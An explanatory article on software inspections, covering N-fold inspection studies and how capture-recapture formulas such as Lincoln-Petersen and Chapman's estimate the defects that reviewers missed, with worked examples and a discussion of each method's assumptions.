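# Independent parallel inspections and capture-recapture estimates of undetected defects

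## What an inspection finds and what it leaves unknown

Software inspection is the organised reading of a requirements document, a design or a program to find defects without running the program. The practice took its usual form at IBM in the 1970s and is still in use. NASA, for example, requires its project managers to carry out peer reviews or inspections of software requirements and report the results. But inspections miss defects. When several reviewers check the same document separately, each finds some defects and overlooks others. Merging their lists usually gives a longer list than any one reviewer produced, and comparing the lists gives some indication of how many defects nobody found. Ecologists developed methods for making this kind of estimate, called capture-recapture, before software engineers adopted them.

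The reviewer of a document can be one person, a team or, more recently, a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text). This raises the question of whether the same comparison could show how much of a task an AI agent (a language model that carries out work on its own) has left undone.

### From separate reading to repair

A requirements document sets out what a system must do, normally before anyone builds it. Lauesen and Vinter's *Preventing Requirement Defects* describes a real one from the Danish instrument maker Brüel & Kjaer, for a product that locates sources of noise by measuring sound at many points around an object such as a washing machine. The document had 20 pages and 107 numbered requirements. One required the application to show the latest measured spectrum during a measurement. Another required it to display all results even if some points had no measurement, since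 a point may be too hot to reach. Programmers and testers work from such a document, so its mistakes carry over into their code and tests. Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi's *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* cites cases where correcting a mistake cost five times as much at the design stage as during requirements analysis, and 100 to 200 times as much once the program was in operation.

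An inspection has at least three steps: preparation, collection and repair (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995, *A Review of Software Inspections*). In preparation, each reviewer reads the document separately and writes down every suspected defect. In collection, usually a meeting, the team reviews these notes, discards mistaken reports and agrees on one list. The author then repairs the document. Fagan's process, described in the 1976 paper that made the method known, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, also had a briefing at the start, a check of the repairs at the end and a moderator in charge. At Fagan's meetings, one participant paraphrased the work aloud, piece by piece, while the others looked for errors. Meetings lasted at most two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that.

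Fagan expected the meeting to find most of the errors and regarded preparation mainly as a way for participants to understand the work, but Porter and colleagues review several later studies in which reviewers found most defects during preparation. Data from 13 inspections suggest that skipping the meeting would have lowered the percentage of defects found by only 5%. This matters for comparing reviewers, which requires the separate lists they made before any discussion. Once the team has merged the lists, nobody can tell who found what unless someone kept the originals.

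### Wrong statements and missing ones

A defect is anything in the inspected work that must be corrected. Older papers also use "fault" or "error". Fagan defined an error as any condition that causes a malfunction or prevents the expected results. This definition covers both incorrect content and omissions, where the document lacks something it should contain.

Suppose a town library commissions a lending system, and the requirements document contains these lines:

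1. A member may borrow up to six books at a time.
2. The loan period is 21 days.
3. The system sends the member a reminder three days before a book is due.
4. On the return of a late book, the system charges the member 20 cents for each day beyond the 14-day loan period.

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. Any attentive reader can notice this, even one who knows nothing about libraries, because both conflicting statements are on the page. The text also lacks a rule for lost books. A lost book never comes back, so under line 4 the system never charges for it. This omission doesn't make any line false, so to notice it, a reviewer must already know that libraries need such a rule and check the text against that knowledge.

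Wiegers, in *Inspecting Requirements*, ranks missing requirements among the hardest errors to detect, because reviewers do not see them while preparing and the person who paraphrases the document at the meeting does not mention them. Most of the remedies he recommends give reviewers something outside the document to compare it with. Reviewers can ask whether every class of user has contributed requirements, go through a list of functions that such products typically have, or draw up a decision table, in which a case without a rule shows up as an empty cell. Fagan's checklists served the same purpose. A sample for design logic has fourteen questions under "missing", four under "wrong" and one under "extra".

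Omissions are also common, at least among the defects that survive into a finished product. Lauesen and Vinter took every fourth of about 800 defect reports on the noise-location system and judged that 107 of these 200 concerned requirements. They traced the 107 to 118 points at which a requirement had been lost or distorted on its way to the programmers. In 45 cases nobody had written the requirement down or passed it on in any other way, while somebody had written down a wrong one in only 8. Of the 45 missing requirements, 24 answered needs that had existed all along but that nobody had recognised. The reports cover one product from one company and date from integration testing onwards, so easily seen defects may already have been removed. Still, the proportions are a reason not to judge an inspection by the contradictions and slips it finds.

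### Ten defects found, but out of how many?

The detection rate is the share of the defects present that a reviewer or group of reviewers finds. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review in which the average rate for inspections of code and design documents was 57%. At that rate, an inspection misses about four in ten defects.

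An inspection gives only the numerator of this fraction. Suppose inspections of two documents find 10 defects each. The first document contained 12, so the reviewers found 83% of them and 2 remain. The second contained 40, so the reviewers found 25% and 30 remain. The manager who must decide whether to send each document on to the programmers or have it inspected again sees a count of 10 for both. That count may be low because the document had few defects or because the reviewers missed many.

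Some organisations compare the count with their historical average. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) explains that a count well above the average is taken as evidence of a poor document, and a count well below it as evidence of a poor inspection. This works only if defect density is roughly constant across documents. If the past average were 20, both documents in the example would be judged the same way, and the judgement would be wrong for the first. When there are fixed limits on the number of defects per page, reviewers may also stop looking once they have found a passing number.

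NASA warns in its software engineering handbook that an inspection done with very little effort or without preparation is very unlikely to have found most of the defects. Records of effort can therefore give reason to doubt a low defect count, but even a diligent inspection doesn't establish how many defects there are in total. Another option is to ask the reviewers how much they think they found. Briand and colleagues mention a study in which the median error of such guesses was zero. That is better than one might expect, although individual guesses could still have been far too high or too low. They also wanted an objective criterion, because nobody can inspect the reasoning behind a guess.

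Nobody can measure the detection rate directly, so Porter and colleagues compare three ways to estimate it. The first is to assume a standard defect density, which is always possible but very inaccurate. The second is to count the defects that appear in testing and use, which is the most accurate method but gives an answer only well after the project is over. The third, capture-recapture, can be more accurate than assuming a density, and it gives an estimate as soon as the inspection ends.

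Fagan's best-known figure, that inspections found 82% of errors, comes from a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit testing then found 8 more per thousand. Acceptance testing and six months of use found none. The 82% is 38 out of 46. The 46 includes only errors found by then, so the true rate could have been lower but not higher.

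### Finding more and estimating the rest

Independent review can serve two aims. One is to find more defects. This is the purpose of N-fold inspection, in which N teams inspect the same document separately and a moderator merges their lists. The other is to estimate how many defects remain after everyone has finished.

The usual tool for the second aim is capture-recapture, which is easiest to explain with fish in a lake. A biologist nets 100 fish, marks them, puts them back and, once they have mixed with the rest, nets another 100. If 50 of these are marked, the first catch was apparently about half the fish in the lake, so the lake holds around 200. If only 5 are marked, the estimate rises to around 2,000. In an inspection, the first reviewer's list of defects corresponds to the marked fish and the second reviewer's list to the second catch. A larger overlap between the lists suggests that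 fewer defects remain undetected, provided that the defects on the first list were no easier for the second reviewer to find than the others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's introduction in software inspection to 1992.

Parallel teams are worthwhile, as Porter and colleagues note, only if they find few defects in common, whereas capture-recapture needs at least two reviewers who find some of the same ones. Suppose two reviewers read the document with 40 defects and each find 10. If they have none in common, the merged list has 20 defects, the best possible result for finding defects, but it gives no basis for estimating whether 20 remain or 200. If they have 5 in common, the merged list has only 15, but an estimate becomes possible. If both find the same 10, perhaps because those were the obvious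 ones, their agreement could be mistaken for proof that none are left, although 30 remain. A group of reviewers can also find 30 of the 40 defects and still estimate that 2 remain instead of 10, so success at finding defects and success at estimating how many remain need separate evidence.

### How researchers know the true total

To check an estimate, researchers need a document whose defects they already know, and one way to get it is to seed a document with defects. Kantorowitz and colleagues had a systems analyst and an expert in costume marketing write a two-page requirements document for a costume shop, then added 18 defects, consisting of missing information, missing vital functions, and contradictions or ambiguities. They chose defects that were common in such documents and could cause serious malfunctions, and they counted only those 18 in the student teams' lists. Testers have also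 long used seeded defects to make estimates directly. For both uses, as Kantorowitz and colleagues acknowledge, the result depends on how closely the seeded defects resemble real ones. Briand and colleagues report an objection from 1984 that seeded defects are much easier to find than real ones.

Seeding also doesn't show how many other defects the document contains. In an experiment that Porter and colleagues describe, reviewers of a C program of more than 4,000 lines found 30 of 45 seeded defects, but the inspections also raised 115 issues, of which about 26 appeared to affect how the program ran. The experimenters could calculate a detection rate for the seeded defects but not for the program's own defects, because they didn't know how many of those there were.

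The other way is to use defects that arose naturally and came to light later. Briand and colleagues used experiments with professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that combined both approaches. Two of the documents, for a cash machine and a parking garage, contained 29 and 27 defects that their writers had made while drafting. Two others were specifications for satellite ground software, initially with 18 and 15 defects that had surfaced in later phases of development. The experimenters put all these defects back before the reviewers began. Two people then matched entries in the reviewers' lists that described the same defect, since one defect can appear in several places and reviewers word it differently. Without that step, two reports of one defect would count as two defects and the overlap would be too small. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models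 for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, moved closer to practice by using requirements documents from a student project course that later guided the actual programming.

Totals of this second kind tend to be too low. In an industrial study of more than 100 inspections, 60% of the issues that reviewers recorded had no effect on how the software operated, and Porter and colleagues point out that testing will never find such defects. A traditional acceptance test also checks the product only against the written requirements, so it can miss a requirement that nobody wrote down. When the "true" total leaves out real defects, detection rates look better than they were, and an estimate that is too low can look accurate.

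The usual measure of accuracy is the relative error, which is the estimated number of defects minus the true number, divided by the true number. For a document with 40 defects, an estimate of 30 has a relative error of −25% and an estimate of 50 has one of +25%. This error is for the total, but a manager deciding whether to inspect again wants to know how many defects remain. If the reviewers have found 25 of the 40, an estimate of 30 implies that 5 remain when the true number is 15, a relative error of about −67%.

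## Having several teams inspect the same document

In *N-Fold Inspection*, Martin and Tsai (1990) proposed having N teams inspect the same requirements document, and thought the method might particularly suit mission-critical software. It is expensive because the organisation pays for the same inspection N times. The benefit depends on how much the teams' defect lists differ.

### How an N-fold inspection works

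The organiser divides the reviewers into small teams and gives every team the complete document. Each team carries out an ordinary inspection, including the meeting, without contact with the others. A moderator then merges the teams' defect lists, removes duplicates and passes the result to the document's author, who repairs everything in one pass.

Merging the teams' defect lists takes work. Two teams may describe the same defect in different words, and Porter and colleagues point out in their 1995 review that some reports may also conflict, which takes time to resolve. The teams in Martin and Tsai's study recorded page and line numbers with their defects, which makes matching easier. This helps less with omissions, because a missing rule has no line number.

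The teams are small because large meetings are inefficient. Kantorowitz and colleagues cite psychological research which concluded that groups of two or three work best, while in a large meeting a few people talk and the rest stay passive. By this reasoning, 27 reviewers should do better as nine teams of three than as one group. The teams can also work at the same time, so the inspections need not take much longer than a single one. Having the teams work one after another, with the author repairing the document in between, avoids duplicate reports, but each team has to wait for the previous repairs.

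Papers on the method call the teams "independent". In everyday use, this means that the teams do not talk to each other. Teams are statistically independent only if the fact that one team has found a particular defect makes it no more or less likely that another team has found it too. Keeping the teams apart does not guarantee statistical independence, because teams that never meet can still notice the same obvious contradictions and overlook the same missing rule.

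### Two studies of a railway system

The first two studies both used a requirements document for a railway traffic control system, and later accounts confuse them. The first study had nine teams and 99 seeded defects according to the text of Kantorowitz and colleagues' paper, but ten teams according to a table in it.

The ten-team study came first, and Martin and Tsai described it as a pilot. Forty software engineers took part, an average of four per team. The user who had written the document was available to the teams for a limited time. Nobody knew the true number of defects. The researchers catalogued the defects the teams found during inspection, added the requirements defects the teams found later while writing specifications and designs, and accepted that others might remain. Each team found only a small part of what all ten found together, and the teams' lists overlapped little.

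In the second study, *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (1992), Schneider, Martin and Tsai had nine teams inspect a document seeded with 99 defects. They wanted to confirm the pilot's results with a document that contained a known number of defects. According to Porter and colleagues' review, the reviewers were 27 graduate students in a software engineering course, grouped into teams of three with roughly equal experience. An average team found 35% of the seeded defects and all nine together found 78%, but no defect appeared on all nine teams' lists.

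The inspection took a week and a half and 324 person-hours, or about 36 hours per team. An average team found about 35 defects, close to one an hour. The other eight teams spent 288 hours and found about 42 more, or one every seven hours. For a system that controls trains, seven hours may be worth spending to catch a defect that would otherwise reach the programmers. For most software, that would be hard to justify with human reviewers, but easier with language models, which can reread a document cheaply.

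### Smaller documents and less experienced students

Kantorowitz and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the kind of system, the length of the document or the skill of the reviewers. They ran six experiments at the Technion in Israel, all with teams of three students. Four used the two-page document for a costume shop, with its 18 seeded defects, and two used a three-page document for an automatic missile launcher, with 17. The inspections lasted between 20 and 40 minutes. One group of seven teams had 20 minutes for the shop document and another had 40. The two groups got roughly the same results, so a lack of time probably did not limit the students.

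Students near the end of their degree got results similar to those in the railway study, where one team found 35.1% of the defects and nine teams together found 77.8%. On the shop document, one team of these students found 38.9% on average and seven teams found 83.3%. On the missile document, one team found 36% and eight teams found 76.4%. Students who had completed only one year of study did much worse. On the missile document, one team found 20.1% and seven teams found 58.8%. On the shop document, one team found 22.9% and eight teams found 62.1%.

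Kantorowitz and colleagues concluded that the reviewers' expertise matters most and that the type and size of the system hardly matter. The evidence for the first claim is good, because both levels of student inspected the same two documents. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the three documents differ in length, subject and number of defects, and the railway teams had hours rather than minutes. The effects of these differences could have cancelled out. In a document with 17 or 18 defects, one defect also changes the result by more than five percentage points.

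Unlike ordinary reviewers, the students heard a lecture beforehand on the types of defect that the experimenters had put in. In one further experiment, the instructor did not explain that students should also look for missing information and missing functions. The students found few defects of these kinds, and Kantorowitz and colleagues discarded the experiment. Unfortunately, they gave no figures for it, although it may reflect ordinary practice better than the experiments they kept. Reviewers who are not told to look for omissions will probably miss many of them, and adding more such reviewers may not help much.

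### Which defects the teams missed

For one run with the shop document, Kantorowitz and colleagues report how many of the seven teams found each defect. Six teams found each of the two easiest defects, both contradictions. In one, the document required a list of customers active over the last three years but also required the system to delete customer data after two years. In the other, it allowed users to cancel orders but elsewhere ruled out cancelling guaranteed orders.

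The three defects that no team found were all omissions. The document did not provide for online help, define what an invoice contains, or distinguish seasonal stock from stock that sells all year.

This agrees with Wiegers' view that missing requirements are among the hardest errors to detect, but one run with 18 defects is weak evidence. Eleven of the 18 were omissions, so if omissions and contradictions were equally hard to find, three missed defects would all be omissions about one time in five. Some omissions were also easy to find. Five of the seven teams noticed that the document did not define what an order contains, although none noticed the same gap for invoices. Schneider and colleagues also compared how hard different classes of defect were to find in the railway document. Together, the discarded experiment and the three missed omissions make it likely that omissions were generally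 harder to find.

### How little overlap is little?

Supporters of N-fold inspection argue that it works because different teams find different defects. Schneider and colleagues found that no defect appeared on all nine lists, and took this as a sign that the teams did not duplicate each other's work. Kantorowitz and colleagues likewise observe that no defect in the shop run was found by all seven teams, and that most defects were each found by fewer than half the teams.

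These observations are only weak evidence that the teams' findings were statistically independent. If each of nine independent teams has a 35% chance of finding a defect, the chance that all nine find it is 0.35⁹, or about 1 in 13,000. With 99 defects, we would expect none to appear on all nine lists, and none did. But we would expect the same result if the teams' findings had overlapped a good deal more than those of independent teams.

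If two teams work independently and each finds a share p of the defects, they can be expected to find p² of them in common and 2p − p² in total. The shared defects therefore make up p/(2 − p) of the merged list, which is 21% when each team finds 35% of the defects and 67% when each finds 80%. So low overlap is normal when each team finds few of the defects, and on its own it does not show that the teams complement each other especially well.

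A better test compares the number of defects the teams found in total with the number that independent teams would have found. If nine independent teams each find 35% of the defects, the chance that all of them miss a given defect is 0.65⁹, or about 2%. They would have found about 98% of the 99 defects and missed about 2. The actual teams found 78% and missed 22, so they duplicated each other's work more than independent teams would have.

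Differences in skill between the teams cannot explain the gap, because they would reduce the share of defects that all the teams miss rather than increase it. If two independent teams each find 35% of the defects, both miss 42%. If one finds 50% and the other 20%, the average is still 35%, but both miss only 40%.

Differences in how hard the defects are to find can explain this. Suppose every team has a 44% chance of finding each of four-fifths of the defects and no chance of finding the rest. A team still finds 35% of all the defects on average, but nine teams together find only about 80%, close to the actual result. After a few teams have inspected the document, most of the easy defects are on the merged list, and further teams mainly find them again. The average detection rate of a single team is therefore a poor guide to how many defects several teams will find together.

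The gap does not explain why some defects are hard to find. *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025), a study from Tsinghua University, makes the same comparison of 98% with 78% and attributes the difference to the students' nearly identical training and shared inspection method. In the study's own experiment, 23 students from different degree programmes inspected requirements documents using two different techniques. Teams that mixed techniques did better than teams that used only one, but teams that mixed degree programmes did no better than uniform ones. This supports the explanation about method. However, even the mixed teams shared some training, because all the students had attended the same sessions on requirements inspection just before the experiment.

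A missing rule may be hard for anyone to notice, or only for people who have taken the same courses. The teams' lists look the same in both cases. If none of the reviewers in the pool have the knowledge needed to notice the missing rule, a tenth team from that pool would probably overlook it as the first nine did, but a reviewer from outside could find it in minutes.

### A model with a limit on what teams can find

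Kantorowitz and colleagues built these differences between defects into a simple model. They ordered the defects from easiest to hardest to find and looked at the share of teams that found each one. In all their experiments, two straight lines approximated the pattern. The first line falls from P, the chance that a single team finds the easiest defect, to zero. The second stays at zero for the remaining defects, so teams can find only a share F of all defects.

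For a defect that one team finds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N teams finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The model treats the teams as independent for any single defect, so all the dependence between them comes from the fact that some defects are harder than others. Averaging over the straight line gives the expected detection rate of N teams:

F × [1 − (1 − (1 − P)^(N+1)) / (P × (N + 1))]

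For a single team, the model reduces to F × P/2. The experimenters put P at 0.9 throughout and F at about 0.8 for the advanced students. This gives 36% for one team, which agrees well with the experiments. The model gives 50% for two teams, 58% for three and 71% for nine, with the ninth team adding only one percentage point.

The model also implies more overlap between teams than chance would produce. If two teams each find 36% of all defects and together find 50%, their findings overlap on about 22% of all defects. This overlap is 43% of their merged list, roughly twice the share expected from two independent teams with the same detection rate.

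Kantorowitz and colleagues wanted managers to use the model to decide how many teams to pay for. They call F the reviewers' level of expertise and suggest 0.6 for students after one year, 0.8 after three years and perhaps 0.9 for professionals. The last figure is a guess, since they tested only students. A manager who wants to find 60% of the defects with reviewers at level 0.9 would need three teams, which should find 65%. For a more precise answer, the manager can measure F by seeding the actual document with representative defects.

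The data do not support the claim that F is a real limit and that a fifth of the defects will escape advanced students no matter how many teams they form. The seven teams with the shop document found 83.3% of the defects on average, which is more than the supposed maximum of 80%. F looks like a limit because the experimenters set it to the share of defects that at least one team in the experiment had found and treated the others as unfindable. But a defect that each team has a 10% chance of finding will escape seven teams almost half the time, and another seven teams might well find it.

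One way to check is to drop the limit by setting F to 1. The straight line then runs all the way to the last defect, and P is chosen to match the result for one team. The table compares the students' results with this second version of the model, the first version, and the prediction for independent teams. The first version uses F = 0.6 for the students with one year of study.

| Document and students | Number of teams | Found by one team | Found by all teams | Predicted for independent teams | Predicted with limit F | Predicted without limit |
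|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, advanced | 9 | 35.1% | 77.8% | 98% | 71% | 86% |
| Shop, advanced | 7 | 38.9% | 83.3% | 97% | 69% | 84% |
| Missile launcher, advanced | 8 | 36.0% | 76.4% | 97% | 70% | 85% |
| Missile launcher, one year of study | 7 | 20.1% | 58.8% | 79% | 52% | 69% |
| Shop, one year of study | 8 | 22.9% | 62.1% | 88% | 53% | 76% |

The prediction for independent teams is too high in every row. The version with a limit is too low in every row, by 6 to 14 percentage points. The version without a limit is within one percentage point for the advanced students with the shop document and too high elsewhere. Some defects are probably very hard but not impossible to find, which would put the true result between these two versions. If so, F is useful for fitting a curve to the results of a few teams, but it does not show how many defects would remain after many more. Capture-recapture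 models that allow for defects of unequal difficulty have the same problem, because they also require assumptions about defects that nobody has found.

Even when F is used to describe expertise, it depends on more than the reviewers. Kantorowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a better inspection method would raise it, and an experiment they discarded suggests that a single instruction about omissions can matter a good deal.

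### Professional programmers at Lucent

Apart from Martin and Tsai's pilot, the N-fold studies used students and seeded documents. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested similar ideas on a commercial project at Lucent Technologies. The developers were writing a compiler for the programmers of Lucent's telephone switches, and the project included more than 55,000 new lines of C++ code. Over 18 months the experiment covered 88 inspections of code units that averaged about 300 lines.

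When a unit was ready, Siy, who had joined the team to run the experiment, randomly chose the reviewers and the form of the inspection. Each unit was inspected by one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. With two teams, the code's author either repaired the defects found by the first team before the second started or left the code alone until both had finished. Inspection by two teams without repairs in between is an N-fold inspection with N = 2, and 33 of the 88 inspections took this form. The experimenters did not try two teams of four because they would have cost too much. They had agreed with the developers to stop any arrangement that proved too slow or found too few defects. After a few months, they discussed the results with the project's managers and dropped inspections by a single reviewer and those with repairs between teams.

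The results gave little support to using several teams. Single reviewers found fewer defects than pairs, but groups of four found no more than pairs did. Dividing the same number of people into two teams made no difference, whether four people worked as two pairs or two people worked as separate one-person teams. An earlier analysis, in Porter and colleagues' 1995 review, had found two pairs more effective than a group of four, but that advantage disappeared as more data came in.

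Effort depended on the total number of reviewers, not on how they were divided into teams, and had a median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines. The median time from the request for an inspection to the end of the meeting was about 10 working days, and adding a second team in parallel did not lengthen it. When two pairs of reviewers worked in sequence, with repairs in between, the process took 20 days, though only four inspections used this arrangement. A University of Maryland summary of the project attributes the delay to scheduling the second inspection. On elapsed time, the experiment supports the N-fold design, in which the teams do not wait for each other.

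### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the studies is what they compared. Schneider and colleagues compared three people with 27, and Kantorowitz and colleagues compared three with 21 or more. In both cases the larger number of people found more. Neither study compared nine teams of three with 27 people organised in some other way, so their results show the value of more reviewers but not whether dividing them into teams helps. The Lucent experiment tested the effect of dividing reviewers into teams and found no benefit, but it never used more than four reviewers on a unit, so it doesn't show what 27 would have found.

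The inspected material also differed. The shop document had nine seeded defects per page, so there were plenty left for a second team to find. The Lucent code had already compiled without warnings, and the inspections found a median of 12 defects per thousand lines, or between three and four in an average unit. Porter and colleagues suggest that several sessions help only where there are more defects than one team can find. They add that the code may have been good, or that larger meetings may have offset the benefit of extra reviewers. Groups of four discarded a larger share of the suspected defects than pairs did, and some of those may have been real.

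The Lucent experiment may also have missed real differences. Porter and colleagues did not know how many defects the code contained, so they had to compare defects found per thousand lines, which depends on the code as well as on the inspection. Random assignment evens out differences in the code only over many inspections, and some arrangements had few. Defect counts also fell during the project, from a median of 18 per thousand lines in the first months to 10 afterwards. The experimenters had concluded from a simulation that five inspections of each kind would be enough to detect a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the detection rate. But their simulated code contained between 53 and 107 defects per thousand lines. Unless the reviewers missed more than three-quarters of the defects, the real code contained fewer, so chance affected the counts more than in the simulation.

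When Porter and colleagues had two teams inspect the same unit, the teams found almost none of the same defects. If each pair had done as well as a pair working alone, two pairs should have found nearly twice as many defects as one, but the experiment showed no significant difference. Perhaps the pairs were less careful when they knew that another team was reading the same code, but random variation could also have hidden a real difference. The experiment therefore does not prove that a second team adds nothing.

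At Lucent, the median share of defects noted before the meeting that more than one reviewer had found was zero, for both pairs and groups of four. For pairs, the small number of defects is enough to explain this. An average inspection found between three and four defects, and reviewers first noticed about 30% of defects at the meeting, so two reviewers together brought perhaps two or three to it. If the reviewers worked independently and each detected 35% of defects, they would share a fifth of those, or about half a defect on average, and in most inspections they would share none.

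The same explanation does not work for groups of four. If four independent reviewers each find 35% of the defects, about half of the defects on the merged list will have been found by more than one reviewer. If each finds 10%, that share drops to 15%, and with so few defects per unit a median of zero becomes likely. The Lucent reviewers therefore probably each found only a small part of the defects, unless they had concentrated on different parts or aspects of the code.

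Porter and colleagues had planned to estimate each unit's total number of defects by capture-recapture, which would have given them the detection rates they lacked. They dropped the plan after checking whether their data suited the method, partly because reviewers often found no defects in common.

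## Estimating the remainder from two reviewers

The estimate that the Lucent experimenters had to give up needs only three counts: the number of defects each of two reviewers found, and the number they both found. Suppose reviewers A and B read the same requirements document separately. A finds 20 defects, B finds 16, and 8 of these are on both lists, so together they have found 28. A table can sort every defect in the document by who found it:

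| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| A missed it | 8 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 16 | unknown | unknown |

B found 8 of A's 20 defects, or 40%. B also found 8 defects that A missed. If these are likewise 40% of the defects A missed, then A missed 20, and neither reviewer found the other 12. The document would then contain about 40 defects.

If A finds n₁ defects, B finds n₂, and they share m, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m, which here is 20 × 16 / 8 = 40. Ecologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. El-Emam and Laitenberger derive it from the four inner cells of the table. If the reviewers are independent, the products of the two diagonals are equal, so 8 times the unknown cell equals 12 × 8, and the unknown cell is 12.

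When calculating a reviewer's detection rate, it is easy to divide the overlap by the wrong list. In an example from Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, a company's engineers find 40 bugs in a product, outside researchers find 20, and 4 bugs are on both lists. The article divides 4 by 20, treats the resulting 20% as the outsiders' detection rate, and estimates 100 bugs in total. But the outsiders found 4 of the engineers' 40 bugs, so their rate is 10% and the estimate should be 200, which is also what the article's own formula gives.

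### Chapman's correction and the margin of error

With lists this short, one shared defect more or less changes the estimate considerably. If A and B had shared 7 defects instead of 8, the estimate would have been 5.7 higher, at 45.7. With 9 shared defects, it would have been only 4.4 lower, at 35.6. Because a chance shortfall raises the estimate more than an equal excess lowers it, the formula overestimates on average. For a document with exactly 40 defects and lists of 20 and 16, the average estimate would be about 41.8.

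The statistician Douglas Chapman corrected this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

(n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For A and B, this gives 21 × 17 / 9 − 1 = 38.7 defects, of which 10.7 remain. The correction adds an imaginary defect that both reviewers found, applies the basic formula and then subtracts the imaginary defect. If the true total is 40, the corrected estimate averages almost exactly 40. The difference between the corrected and basic estimates shrinks as the lists and their overlap grow.

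Chapman's formula corrects the average, but single estimates still vary widely. In the same document with 40 defects, A and B would share exactly 8 only about a quarter of the time. About a third of the time, they would share either 6 or fewer, which gives an estimate of 50 or more, or 10 or more, which gives an estimate below 32. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, therefore recommend reporting a range with the single number.

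The textbook range is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For A and B the standard error is about 6.5, so the range is 26 to 51. The lower end is impossible because the reviewers have already found 28 defects.

A more careful calculation uses an urn comparison from *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (Rudner, 1977). The urn contains one ball for every defect, and the 20 balls for defects A found are red. B draws 16 balls at random. For any assumed total, the hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each number of red balls among the 16. If the urn held 29 balls, B would draw 8 or fewer red ones less than 2% of the time. If it held 74, B would draw 8 or more less than 2.5% of the time. Rejecting totals that make the observed overlap of 8 this unlikely leaves a 95% confidence interval from 30 to 73 defects.

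So between 2 and 45 defects remain, and the two reviewers together found between 38% and 93% of the total. A manager deciding whether to order another inspection learns little from these ranges, even though every assumption behind the calculation holds in this example.

A narrower range requires more shared defects. Rudner gives the example of a program with about 150 errors, where the standard error of the estimate should be no more than 30. Each of two debuggers would have to find about 45 errors, and they could expect to share 13. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, reports a stricter warning that the expected overlap should exceed 20 for the estimate to be nearly unbiased. In a document with 40 defects, each reviewer would then have to find more than 28, or over 70%, whereas whole inspections find 57% on average. Chapman's correction removes most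 of the bias at much smaller overlaps, but it can't make up for the missing information.

### What must be true of the document and its reviewers

The calculation is valid only for a closed population, meaning A and B must face the same defects. Both need the same version of the document, and the author must not repair anything until both have finished. If the author had corrected A's 20 defects before B started, B could not have found any of them. Briand and colleagues consider this condition met in ordinary inspections, because everyone normally receives the same document. It is harder to meet when people debug a program. Rudner notes that corrections can introduce new errors, and that two debuggers who correct the same error differently end up with different programs.

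The estimate also needs a clear definition of what counts as a defect. The Microsoft article limits its estimates to specific kinds of bug, such as memory corruption or errors in documentation, because other categories, such as suggestions for new features, have no natural limit. For a requirements document, A and B should agree beforehand whether an awkward but unambiguous sentence counts as a defect.

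The reviewers must also be statistically independent, and keeping them apart does not guarantee this. If B has seen A's notes, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Dividing the chapters between them makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

At least one reviewer must be equally likely to find each defect. The two need not be equally good, and in the example A found more. If B meets this condition, the share of A's defects that B also found is a fair guide to the share B found of the defects A missed, even if A found only easy ones.

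In practice, both reviewers tend to find the easy defects. Suppose the document is also missing ten rules, and neither A nor B knows enough to notice. Their lists stay the same and the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 50. Rudner similarly writes that when some errors are intrinsically harder to find, the result is in effect an estimate of the easier ones. Different search techniques can have the opposite effect, because two people who look in different places find fewer of the same defects, which raises the estimate. Rudner did not know which effect would be stronger.

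Evidence from finished software suggests that some defects are much harder to find than others. *Persistent Software Errors*, a study of two large programs for military aircraft, examined errors that went undetected until the software was in operation. The largest category was omitted logic, where the code did not handle something the task required.

### Preparing the lists

The last two conditions concern how the data are prepared. Someone has to recognise when A and B have reported the same defect and remove reports that aren't defects. Mistakes here can change the result as much as chance does. The table shows the estimates the basic formula gives for A's and B's lists after different mistakes.

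| What went wrong | A's list | B's list | Shared | Estimated total | Estimated remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 16 | 8 | 40 | 12 |
| Two shared defects not recognised as the same | 20 | 16 | 6 | 53.3 | 23.3 |
| Two pairs of different defects merged | 20 | 16 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Four false reports by A left in | 24 | 16 | 8 | 48 | 16 |
| One false report by both left in | 21 | 17 | 9 | 39.7 | 10.7 |
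| Four defects that only A found wrongly discarded | 16 | 16 | 8 | 32 | 8 |

Two missed matches almost double the estimated remainder. Each one turns a shared defect into two singletons, entries that seem to come from only one reviewer. The merged list grows from 28 entries to 30, although the reviewers have found nothing more, and B now seems to have found only 6 of A's 20 defects. Merging different defects lowers the estimate and makes the document look almost finished.

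False reports usually raise the estimate because the other reviewer is unlikely to make the same mistake. With four false reports on A's list, B seems to have found only a third of A's defects instead of 40%, so the 8 defects that only B found lead to a higher estimate of how many A missed. A confusing passage can mislead both reviewers, though, and a shared false report lowers the estimate slightly.

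A strict moderator can also cause errors. If the moderator rejects four real defects from A's list because only A reported them, the estimated remainder falls to 8, but the true remainder rises to 16 because nobody will repair those four.

Omissions are the hardest defects to match. In the library's requirements, both reviewers would cite lines 2 and 4 when reporting the contradiction about the loan period, so their reports would be easy to match. For the missing rule about lost books, A might write "No charge if the book never comes back" beside line 4, while B might write "What about lost or damaged books?" at the end of the document. These reports overlap in substance, although they appear in different places and share hardly a word. Two reports beside the same line can also concern different omissions, because a missing rule has no line of its own and each reviewer has to choose where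 to note it.

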